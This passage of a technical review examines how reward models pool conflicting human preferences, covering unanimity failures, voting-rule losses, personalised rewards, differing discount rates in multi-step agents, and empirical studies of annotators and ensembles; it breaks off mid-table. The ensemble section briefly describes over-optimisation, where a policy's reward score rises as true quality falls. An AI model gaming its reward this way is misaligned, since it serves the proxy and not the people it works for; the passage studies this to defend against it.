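The negative weights arise because labels record which response wins but not by how much. C and D each beat A two times out of three, so the model should score both moderately above A. Suppose the weight on harmlessness were 0.1. C is low in harmlessness, so it would need a helpfulness weight of 0.68 to reach a reward of 0.38. With those weights, D's reward would be 2.6, and the model would predict that D beats A 93% of the time. Negative weights on both features fit the win rates better.

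Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. A large reward gap on a disputed pair increases the loss whichever response it favors, because some annotators chose the other one. Disputed pairs therefore limit the size of the weights. Within that limit, comparisons that are more common, or whose responses differ more in their features, have the most influence on the weights. A and B differ by only 0.1 on each feature, so ranking them correctly does little to reduce the loss.

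The failure depends on the model having too few features for the number of responses. If the model could give each response any score, the Borda theorem implies that B would score above A, because B has the higher average win rate. With d features, a linear reward can reproduce any scores for up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent. Real reward models have hundreds or thousands of features, but their training data usually contain far more responses than that.

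### Following the majority

The fitted reward also fails a condition that Ge and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency. This condition applies when the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some linear reward can produce, and it requires the pooled model to produce that ranking. In the example, the majority ranks D first, then C, B and A, and a reward equal to helpfulness produces this order.

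One remedy is to replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. When each response can have any score, the model then follows the Copeland rule. Xiao and colleagues propose this change because the Copeland rule satisfies majority consistency. It also respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that majority labels still guarantee majority consistency when rewards are linear, but that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can always respect unanimity. Such a rule treats a unanimous pair like one that splits 51% to 49%. When no linear reward can match every majority, the rule must reverse at least one, which may be unanimous.

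Ge and colleagues avoid this by treating unanimous preferences as hard constraints. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds a ranking from the top:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins.
2. Consider only the rankings that a linear reward can produce and that keep every unanimous preference.
3. Put first the response with the most wins among those that such a ranking can place first. Then fill the second position in the same way, and so on.

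The resulting rule satisfies both conditions. If someone moves the rule's top response up in their own ranking, that response also stays on top. For m responses, the rule requires solving on the order of m² linear programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The rule has two limitations for RLHF. It chooses only a ranking, which many weights can produce, but the trained policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Protecting unanimous preferences also achieves little when there are hardly any. Hollender and Kraiczy note that unanimity becomes less likely as the number of raters grows, and consider the condition more relevant to a handful of written principles than to a large group of raters.

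### More flexible models and more even data

A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee that unanimous preferences survive. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can occur with polynomial rewards of any fixed degree. For degree d, they arrange d(d + 1) + 2 responses (4 for degree 1, 112 for degree 10) so that the best-fitting polynomial falls in a direction that every annotator likes. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and bounded parameters, and conjecture that it extends to transformers of fixed size. But they place the responses to cause the failure, so we can't infer from the proofs how often it happens in practice.

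Changing the data can help more. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. The linear reward with the lowest loss respects every unanimous preference, including those between responses not in the data, if the directions cover all possibilities evenly, all the lengths are equal, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference.

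The proof relies on the symmetry of the data, which ensures that turning the weights towards an annotator's own direction, without changing their overall size, always lowers that annotator's loss. If the fitted weights contradicted a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction everyone prefers would bring them closer to every annotator's direction. This would lower the total loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

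The developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this step alone puts B above A. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy show that covering the directions evenly is not sufficient without equal lengths.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with perfectly even data, but this is not clearly a defect. If annotators have only two directions of preference, the condition requires the model to switch completely from one to the other when a group's share passes 50%. A developer may prefer a compromise that changes gradually with the group's share.

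### How far the rewards have to bend

Ge and colleagues' rule assumes that each annotator's ranking is linear in the features, which real rankings may not be. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone prefers the middle one. A linear reward can only rise or fall along the feature, so it cannot rank the middle response first.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much such preferences depart from linearity. They add a correction to each response's score,

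r(y) = θ · x(y) + ε(y),

and look for the smallest total correction, or slack, that satisfies every unanimous and majority preference by at least a margin η. If the majority preferences contain cycles, they drop enough of them to break the cycles but keep all the unanimous ones. A solution always exists. For m responses, the total slack is at most about η × m²/4, and some cases need at least half of that. Because the bound is proportional to η, which the developer chooses, a small total doesn't by itself show that the preferences are nearly linear.

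A new response has no correction of its own, so only the linear part can score it. A second version therefore adds a penalty for each required preference that the linear part fails to satisfy by the margin. Nasipuri and colleagues compared both versions with a linear Bradley-Terry fit on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions, giving 2,000 responses with 768 features each. The table shows the share of required preferences that each linear reward reversed.

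| Method | All | Unanimous | Other majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack with penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The penalised version reduced violations by 16.12 percentage points, or 92%. Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same preferences they used for fitting, so the result doesn't show that the advantage extends to new responses. The methods also have different aims. The Bradley-Terry fit is designed to match how often people choose each response, so it gains little from ordering a three-to-two split correctly. Even so, it reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure that Ge and colleagues proved possible also occurs with real rankings.

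### Training losses that imitate voting rules

Instead of adding constraints, a developer can change the training loss. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses to imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons. Let Δ be the reward gap between two responses, and let s be +1 if the annotator chose the first and −1 if they chose the second. The loss for the Copeland rule is

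−s × tanh(k × (sigmoid(Δ/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2) × Δ².

Tanh levels off for large inputs, so once the model ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap brings little further benefit. The numbers k and τ control how sharply tanh levels off, and the last term keeps the gaps finite. The loss for the Kemeny rule is sigmoid(−sΔ/τ), a smooth count of disagreements.

The first loss does not clearly implement the Copeland rule. An and colleagues prove that it favours the majority's choice on any single pair, but note that the ordinary logistic loss does too. Copeland counts a narrow majority as much as a large one, whereas the first loss adds up individual labels, so a pair on which 90% agree has four times the influence of one on which 60% agree. When k is very large and λ very small, minimising this loss amounts to minimising the number of disagreements with individual labels, which is the Kemeny rule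 again.

An and colleagues also list Pareto optimality among the properties of the Bradley-Terry loss, majority-based rules and a linear version of the Kemeny rule. The standard forms of these rules respect unanimity when every response can have its own score, but Ge and colleagues show that each can violate it when the rewards must be linear.

### Learning a reward for each person

All these methods aim to find one score for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for giving up that aim. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a single reward will favour directness, and the chatbot will suit the minority badly. Someone in the minority on formality, length and technical detail is poorly served on all three. With personal rewards, each group could get the style it prefers. Disagreement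 between people would also no longer produce cycles that the reward model has to fit.

A developer can personalise a model by learning a short list of numbers for each user, training a small add-on to the language model, or putting the user's past conversations in the prompt. Some methods split the reward into a shared part and a personal part. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language tasks.

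Some of the drawbacks of personalisation are practical. Each user has to supply enough data, separate parameters for every user take up a lot of storage, and a prompt can hold only a limited history. Gârbacea also warns of filter bubbles, systems that lock in a person's current values, and psychological manipulation. The proposed safeguard is to personalise only within safety limits that apply to everyone. But people disagree about those limits too, so the developer would still have to pool preferences to set them.

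Personalisation is also impossible when one decision affects many people. Wojtowicz and colleagues study preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, where people who disagree are subject to the same policy.

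## Do annotators who are consistent over time yield a consistent pooled reward?

Annotators who are consistent over time do not yield a consistent pooled reward if they discount the future at different rates and the developer adds up their scores with fixed weights. An agent that follows the pooled reward may repeatedly abandon its plans, even if every annotator would keep to theirs. This problem affects agents that act over many steps, but not the scoring of a single response, which involves no plan.

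### Rewards that arrive in steps

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Reinforcement learning usually values a plan by the discounted sum of its rewards,

V = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + ...,

where r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its full value, and with γ = 0.5 it counts for 0.1%.

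A reward has the Markov property if it depends only on the current state and action. A bonus for resting after three days of work lacks this property unless the state records how long the agent has worked.

A person is dynamically consistent if their preference today between two courses of action for tomorrow is still their preference tomorrow. This holds for anyone with Markovian rewards and a constant discount factor γ, because each of tomorrow's options is worth γ times as much today as it will be tomorrow, which leaves their order unchanged.

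People differ in how steeply they discount. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the psychological evidence, finds that these differences are stable over time and partly heritable, so they are more than random noise in people's answers.

### How the pooled agent ends up with its worst plan

Pitis gives an example in which an agent chooses to work or play each day. We can treat the agent's two objectives as two annotators. The first gets 0.5 from each day of play and has a discount factor of 0.5. The second gets 0.3 from each day of work and has a discount factor of 0.9. The pooled value of a plan is the sum of its values to the two annotators.

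| Plan | Value to the play annotator | Value to the work annotator | Pooled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Valued today, if the agent also played tomorrow, the first annotator would gain 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second would lose 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the gain is 0.5 and the loss only 0.3, so the agent plays again and plans to start work the day after. This repeats every day, so the agent plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

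No Markovian pooled reward can single out the best plan. That plan treats the first day differently, but the example has only one state, so under any Markovian reward some policy that treats every day alike is optimal. Randomising does not help, since playing with probability p each day is worth 3 − 2p, which is highest when the agent never plays.

### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis proves that the conflict is general. No pooled preference satisfies all of the following conditions:

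- The individuals and the pool all rank uncertain futures by expected utility.
- The individuals and the pool are all dynamically consistent.
- Pareto indifference holds.
- The pooling rule accepts any set of individual preferences that meet the first two conditions, and it ignores nobody.

The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the pooled value a weighted sum of individual values with the same weights everywhere. Suppose the agent takes some action now and can then follow either of two policies. Let D_i be the difference between the values of these policies to individual i, measured at the next step. There are two ways to compute the pooled difference as it looks now. Discounting each individual's difference first and then pooling gives

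w_1 γ_1 D_1 + w_2 γ_2 D_2.

Pooling first and then applying the pool's own discount factor γ gives

γ × (w_1 D_1 + w_2 D_2).

The two results must agree for every pair of policies. For a pair between which only the second individual is indifferent, D_2 is zero and w_1 γ_1 D_1 = γ w_1 D_1, so γ = γ_1. A pair between which only the first individual is indifferent gives γ = γ_2. The two individuals must therefore have the same discount factor, but the last condition allows them to differ. Pitis constructs both pairs by randomizing between two policies, with probabilities that make one individual indifferent between the mixture and a third policy.

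If everyone has the same discount factor, the conflict disappears and the weighted sum of their Markovian rewards works as the pooled reward. Pitis also extends the result to agents that choose randomly according to Luce's rule, as language models do, but describes this extension as practical rather than as a consequence of rationality.

### Weights that change as the agent acts

Pitis's way out is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. Each individual i gets one extra number, y_i, which starts at 1. After each step the agent updates it,

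new y_i = y_i × γ_i / γ,

and then uses w_i × y_i as that individual's weight. If the pool's discount factor is 0.9, the work annotator's weight stays at 1 and the play annotator's falls by a factor of 5/9 each day. The pooled reward for playing is then 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while work always pays 0.3. The agent plays once and then works, as it planned.

This reward is not Markovian in the original state, because the same action earns different rewards on different days. It becomes Markovian once the state includes the numbers y_i. Storing the whole history would also work, but the number of possible states would grow exponentially with its length.

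A drawback of the remedy is that it leaves the pool's discount factor undetermined. Pitis mentions using the highest individual factor, or choosing the factor at each step so that the weights sum to one, and regards the choice as an open ethical question. The choice scales all the weights equally, so it does not change which plan is best from a given starting point, but it does affect comparisons between situations with different histories.

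A more serious problem is that the first day's preferences determine everything the agent does afterwards. After ten days, the play annotator's weight is 0.3% of the work annotator's. If the annotators' tastes change, the agent still carries out the old plan.

Pitis therefore proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones:

new y_i = η × (y_i × γ_i / γ) + (1 − η) × (i's current initial weight).

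In a test of this rule, the agent's taste for daily play changes over ten days to a taste for playing once every ten days. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 under the first day's preferences. With η = 0, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 under the same preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. That is only 3% less than with η = 1, and the agent still adapts to the new taste, but it is no longer fully dynamically consistent.

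### Groups with different discount rates

Economists found the same conflict in households and committees. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011; final version 2015) gives an example in which Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose by adding their utilities. The total is 20 for 10 units today and 19.5 for 15 units tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait for the 15.

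Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum has this bias towards the present if the people with positive weight share a utility function but have different discount factors. The further away the rewards are, the more the most patient person dominates the sum. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. An analyst who fits a single discount curve to the whole group could therefore conclude that its members are inconsistent when none of them are. A developer who fits a model to pooled labels about delayed outcomes could make the same mistake.

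Giving the group the average discount factor makes it consistent but can violate unanimity. The next table, adapted from another of their examples, shows how two changes to a three-day plan affect people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Change on days 1, 2 and 3 | Factor 0 | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| B: +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

In a group of just the people with factors of 0 and 1, everyone wants change A, but a pool with the average factor of 0.5 rejects it. More generally, Jackson and Yariv show that a smooth pooled utility that is consistent in their sense and respects unanimity must use one person's discount factor. If no two people share a discount factor, that person is a dictator.

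Voting among the three people does not help, because A beats the original plan, B beats A, and the original plan beats B, each by two votes to one.

Jackson and Yariv also ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose payments for other people. Coloured tokens stood for payments at different dates, and each recipient's exchange rates for the colours represented a discount factor. Three quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. The recipients were consistent by design, so the inconsistency came from how participants combined the recipients' interests.

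Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a similar result for groups whose members can have different streams of consumption. A group preference that satisfies the Pareto condition, does not depend on the past and is consistent over time must be a weighted sum of additive individual utilities. If it is also stationary, meaning that delaying two plans equally does not change their ranking, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

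Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements. Time consistency requires a plan that is best today to remain best later. Time invariance requires the group to rank future plans the same way whatever the date. A person with a constant discount factor satisfies both. A weighted sum for people with different discount factors can satisfy either requirement, but not both. It is time-invariant if the weights stay fixed, and time-consistent if each person's weight at step t is proportional to w_i × γ_i^t. Pitis's remedy produces the latter weights.

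Millner and Heal illustrate the choice with twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each an equal share. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent far more than patient Bertha. A planner who gives them equal weight again would want to take money from Bertha, who saved it. A time-consistent planner would leave the division alone, since Ada has already had the early spending she wanted. Shrinking weights are easier to defend when the decision has a natural starting date, such as the inheritance, because they are equivalent to fixed weights on each person's utility over the whole period since then.

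Other solutions relax different assumptions. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) points out that Jackson and Yariv fix both the weights and a stream of consumption that everyone shares, which removes the main way to resolve the conflict. If people could consume separately, the impatient could consume more early and the patient more later. An agent whose actions affect everyone at once has less room for such trades.

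*Monotone additive statistics* (2021) instead drops the requirement that the group have expected discounted utility. It studies rewards that arrive at an uncertain date, and replaces that date with the fixed date each person finds equally good. Suppose a reward arrives either now or in two days, with equal probability. For discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the equivalent dates are 0.68 and 0.95 days from now, and their average is 0.81. Delaying every option by a day raises each of these numbers by exactly one, so the delay does not reverse the group's preference. The paper proves that if the group must have expected discounted utility, only dictatorship satisfies the Pareto condition, even for these simple options.

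### Counting steps

Pitis's theorem shows that the pooled agent needs some memory. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows how much. In its main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. A one-time investment of $1 million each would raise their yearly earnings to $6 million each, starting the following year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

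| Years before investing | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never invest | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years, although Alice would invest at once and Bob never would. Their rewards are identical, so the conflict comes entirely from their discount factors. If they replanned every year with equal weights, they would always decide to wait two more years and never invest.

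An agent without memory could invest with a fixed probability each year. A probability of 1/4 gives a total of 13.67, which is better than investing at once or never but worse than counting to two. (The paper assigns the 1/4 to waiting, but the total it reports matches a 1/4 chance of investing.)

Bahmani and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember at most the current state and the number of steps taken. After finitely many steps, it can follow the most patient principal permanently, using the others' preferences only to break ties. An algorithm can find the best such plan in polynomial time if the discount factors are not too close together. If they are very close, the agent may have to count for a long time before it can switch. In one example with factors of 10/19 and 11/21, which differ by less than 0.003, their calculation runs to 762 steps. Deciding whether a memoryless plan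 can reach a given total is NP-hard, so forbidding memory does not make planning easier.

In tests on randomly generated decision problems with up to 100,000 states, the algorithm was fast enough to use when the states and rewards are known. Language-model agents have far too many possible states to list, so the more useful result for them is that a step counter is enough memory.

### When the problem reaches language models

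Ordinary RLHF avoids the problem because it has only one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts ordinary RLHF, which needs no discount factor, with training agents that call tools and act over many steps, where the objective is a discounted sum of rewards.

In practice, nearly all training frameworks for language models still set γ to 1, meaning no discounting, and often give a single reward at the end, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a single final reward for agents that take many turns. If every principal's reward has γ = 1, a weighted sum of the rewards is dynamically consistent. But the developer gets this consistency by overriding any time preferences the principals have. Pitis notes that this would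 be justified if there were an objectively correct time preference, and leaves open whether there is one.

The conflict would appear in an agent that earns rewards along the way for principals who discount differently. Suppose an agent maintains a company's software for a sales manager who wants new features this week and an engineer who wants the software to stay reliable for years. If the agent replans each morning and gives their preferences equal weight, it could postpone repairs indefinitely.

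The developer could carry the weights forward, as Pitis proposes. Alternatively, each manager's reward model could score the complete record of the project, with that manager's discounting built into the score, and the developer could average the results. The theorem does not rule this out, because the averaged reward depends on the whole history. The agent stays consistent as long as it always measures value from the start of the project.

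Some ways of pooling scores require the agent to remember past rewards, even if all annotators have the same discount factor. Suppose an agent can give one point to either of two annotators at each of ten steps. If the developer takes the minimum of the two scores at every step, all plans are worth 0. If the developer takes the minimum of the two totals at the end, the best plan gives each annotator five points, so the agent must remember how many points it has given each of them. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) discusses this choice for non-linear formulas in general and adds a third option, which is to apply the formula to average totals over many runs. The three methods are guaranteed to agree only if the formula is linear.

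Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need all three at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to tasks with toxic substances and must limit each worker's exposure per day, per month and over the long run. Their framework still gives every objective the same discount factor, so it does not cover principals who also differ in patience.

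## What has been measured on real annotators and on ensembles of reward models?

Real annotators are often inconsistent, and training a model on their pooled judgments tends to hide disagreements between them. Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces errors that differ between members but not errors they share. These studies measure stability, accuracy and resistance to over-optimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. They do not compare menu independence, separability or conditional indifference before and after pooling.

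### Do annotators have stable preferences?

A theorem that assumes every annotator has some property is of little use if annotators lack it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, checked a more basic property, whether a person rates similar content similarly. In two datasets with 100-point ratings, they looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, which records conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% of 673 pairs were.

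The second figure overstates the problem because in 392 of the 673 cases, the two prompts differ in meaning and one deserves a higher rating. When the prompts had the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But only three pairs of prompts had the same meaning, so these percentages may not hold for other content.

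PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no preference to report. They classify 14 as preferences that people constructed on the spot from whatever consideration came to mind. They selected these cases because the ratings differed, so the counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

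The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators choose partly at random, so variation in their choices does not by itself contradict it. The model fails when those choices depend on something the reward leaves out, such as the order of the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues cite older psychological experiments in which irrelevant alternatives changed people's choices, so some individuals lack menu independence even before pooling. In other experiments, people chose A over B but rated B higher, which no single score can explain. The analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues covers repeated and reworded items and does not test either effect.

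Inconsistent annotators can affect the pooled verdict. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half. The rating scale may explain part of this difference, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, though removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

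### How pooled models score contested responses

Standard pipelines treat disagreement between annotators as noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that keep each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has four annotators per pair of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding pairs with only ties and slight preferences. In samples examined by hand, length was a cause of disagreement in 38% and 44% of cases respectively, and errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to reflect taste or an unclear prompt rather than carelessness.

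They then trained reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average score gap for one model, which was trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels to predict helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Annotators' judgments of the pair | Average score gap |
|---|---|
| No one rejects the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Some prefer each response | 1.22 |
| Some strongly prefer each response | 1.34 |
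| Most call it a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models score contested pairs much like agreed ones. This model does make some distinction: the gap between its scores for the two responses in a contested pair is between half and two thirds of the way from its gap for ties to its gap for agreed pairs. But the gap is larger for pairs with strong disagreement than for contested pairs in general, whereas a model that represented the whole population should tend to narrow it.

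The last row is the closest of these results to a test of indifference. Bradley-Terry models have the same difficulty with MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie. On these pairs, a model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning, and one trained on all labels gave it 58%. Skywork-Reward, a larger published reward model, gave it 76%. These figures can't fall below 50%, because they are for whichever response the model scored higher. Some annotators also did have a preference. Training on all labels reduced confidence on pairs where annotators agreed as well, from 79% to 67%, so the effect was not specific to ties.

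Zhang and colleagues had more success with models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. Given one random contested pair and one random agreed pair, these models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard reward models to tell which was which.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compares three ways of pooling on the same dataset, HateXplain, which contains about 20,000 online posts, each labelled by three annotators as hate speech, offensive or normal. The models are classifiers, not reward models, but the training methods resemble voting, label pooling and the linear pool. The third method learns a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averages the predicted probabilities.

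| Training method | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, contested posts | Confidence in boundary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Shares of the three labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Mean of annotator-specific predictions | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Boundary errors are mistakes on posts that some annotators labeled hate speech and others labeled offensive. Accuracy means agreement with the majority label, which partly explains the drop on contested posts. If three annotators split two to one on a post, even one of them picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time. The first two methods are equally accurate, which is unsurprising because the majority label has the largest share. Using the shares mainly makes the model less confident when it is wrong.

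Averaging the annotator-specific predictions reduced confidence further but worsened accuracy on contested posts. On those labelled "offensive", accuracy fell to 24.5%, compared with 45.4% under majority labels. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that averaging can remove minority views even if the separate outputs reflect them. Training on annotators separately therefore achieves little if the developer then pools their predictions.

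HateXplain also offers some evidence about why people disagree, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts split between hate speech and offensive, 58% of annotator pairs with different labels highlighted words that overlapped by at least half. These pairs had noticed much the same evidence but set different thresholds for calling it hate speech. With only three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues cannot tell whether these thresholds come from culture or personal interpretation.

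### More than one acceptable answer

Some disagreements disappear when people may approve of several responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Both 1957 and 1963 can be acceptable dates for Malaysia's independence, for example, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of them approved each of two or more responses, so picking one winner would discard at least one response that most of its judges accepted.

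The figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If every judgment were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every response, so an acceptable runner-up can survive unless training pushes the policy strongly towards the top-scoring response.

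The best response or system can also change from prompt to prompt. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) compared leaderboards pooled over all prompts with a method that learns a maximal lottery for each prompt. Any model with a positive probability in the lottery counts as a winner. They tested ten language models on 8,742 prompts, using preferences from three external judges, each with a consistent ranking.

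The F1 score measures how well each method recovered the winners on individual prompts. It is high only if a method finds most of the true winners and adds few false ones. On the language-model benchmark, the pooled maximal lottery scored 0.25 and the prompt-specific method scored 0.30. In a driving simulation with five agents and 256 settings, they scored 0.51 and 0.71. One set of winners for all prompts is therefore a poor guide to the winners on a particular prompt. However, the prompt-specific method was not much better on the language-model benchmark, and the scores do not show how often the overall winner loses on a single prompt.

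Ma and colleagues also used a simulation to isolate the effect of pooling people's preferences. With one simulated voter, a prompt-specific Bradley-Terry model did about as well as the lottery. With three or five voters it did worse, as expected when pooled preferences contain cycles. Such cycles may matter less on the real benchmark, where the simplest prompt-specific Bradley-Terry model beat the lottery method head to head by an average margin of 0.014, although Ma and colleagues write in the text that the lottery method beat every competitor.

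### How well shared features predict individuals

If people value the same features and differ only in their weights, the average of their rewards is also a weighted sum of those features. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model on that assumption. It learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each user a mixture of them, with non-negative weights that sum to one. For a new user, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights. Each shared function is linear in 4,096 features from an existing reward model. The pooled Bradley-Terry model in the comparison is linear in the same features, so the two methods differ mainly in whether everyone gets the same reward. The table gives the share of new comparisons that each method predicted correctly.

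| Data | One pooled model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1,286 users | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| Simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |

We can't use the third row to test the assumption, because Bose and colleagues built the simulated users as weighted mixtures of ten reward models. The gains on real people are better evidence that shared functions capture some of the differences between them. On PRISM, the method had only about four training examples per user, yet it was as accurate for new users as for those whose data was used to learn the shared functions.

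This does not establish a common attribute structure. Bose and colleagues assume the linear form and do not test it against a model with interactions between users and features. They chose the number of shared functions by cross-validation from values between 2 and 50, so the accuracy figures don't show how few are enough. The functions also have no fixed meaning, so one of them could contain an interaction between a response's tone and its accuracy.

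An accuracy of 71% also leaves many choices unexplained. Some may be inconsistent answers that no model could predict, especially in PRISM, where people sometimes gave the same exchange very different ratings. Others may reflect tastes that the shared functions don't capture. Asking people the same questions again would help separate inconsistency from these tastes.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* extends this approach by having personal reward models vote. It tests the method on simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose rewards are weighted sums of six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and purity. With 20 comparisons per annotator, the fitted models ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. This shows that the weights are easy to recover when rewards have the assumed form, but not that real moral preferences have that form.

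The voting results are more relevant to pooling. Juries of 30 simulated annotators voted on three questions under four rules. When all jurors came from the same century, the rules produced the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed centuries, they did so in one of three. The paper suggests that the choice of rule matters more for diverse juries. But the 20th-century juries were almost as divided as the mixed ones, with an average correlation of 0.08 to 0.09 between jurors' rankings, and all four rules still agreed on all three questions. So the amount of disagreement alone doesn't determine whether the voting rule matters.

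### What ensembles gain

The members of an ensemble are supposed to estimate the same thing. Coste and colleagues treated a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained five much smaller models on those labels. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. Disagreement in this experiment is error by construction, since no group of simulated annotators has different preferences.

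The policy generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest pooled score. By the large model's scores, the ensembles improved the result over an average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually reduced true quality, but selecting by the minimum or by the mean minus a variance penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, these last two methods still needed a small penalty for drifting from the reference policy to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance.

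Eisenstein and colleagues found less favourable results with human preference data. For Reddit summaries, they selected the best of many candidates and compared it with the starting model's summary. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, to evaluate the results.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
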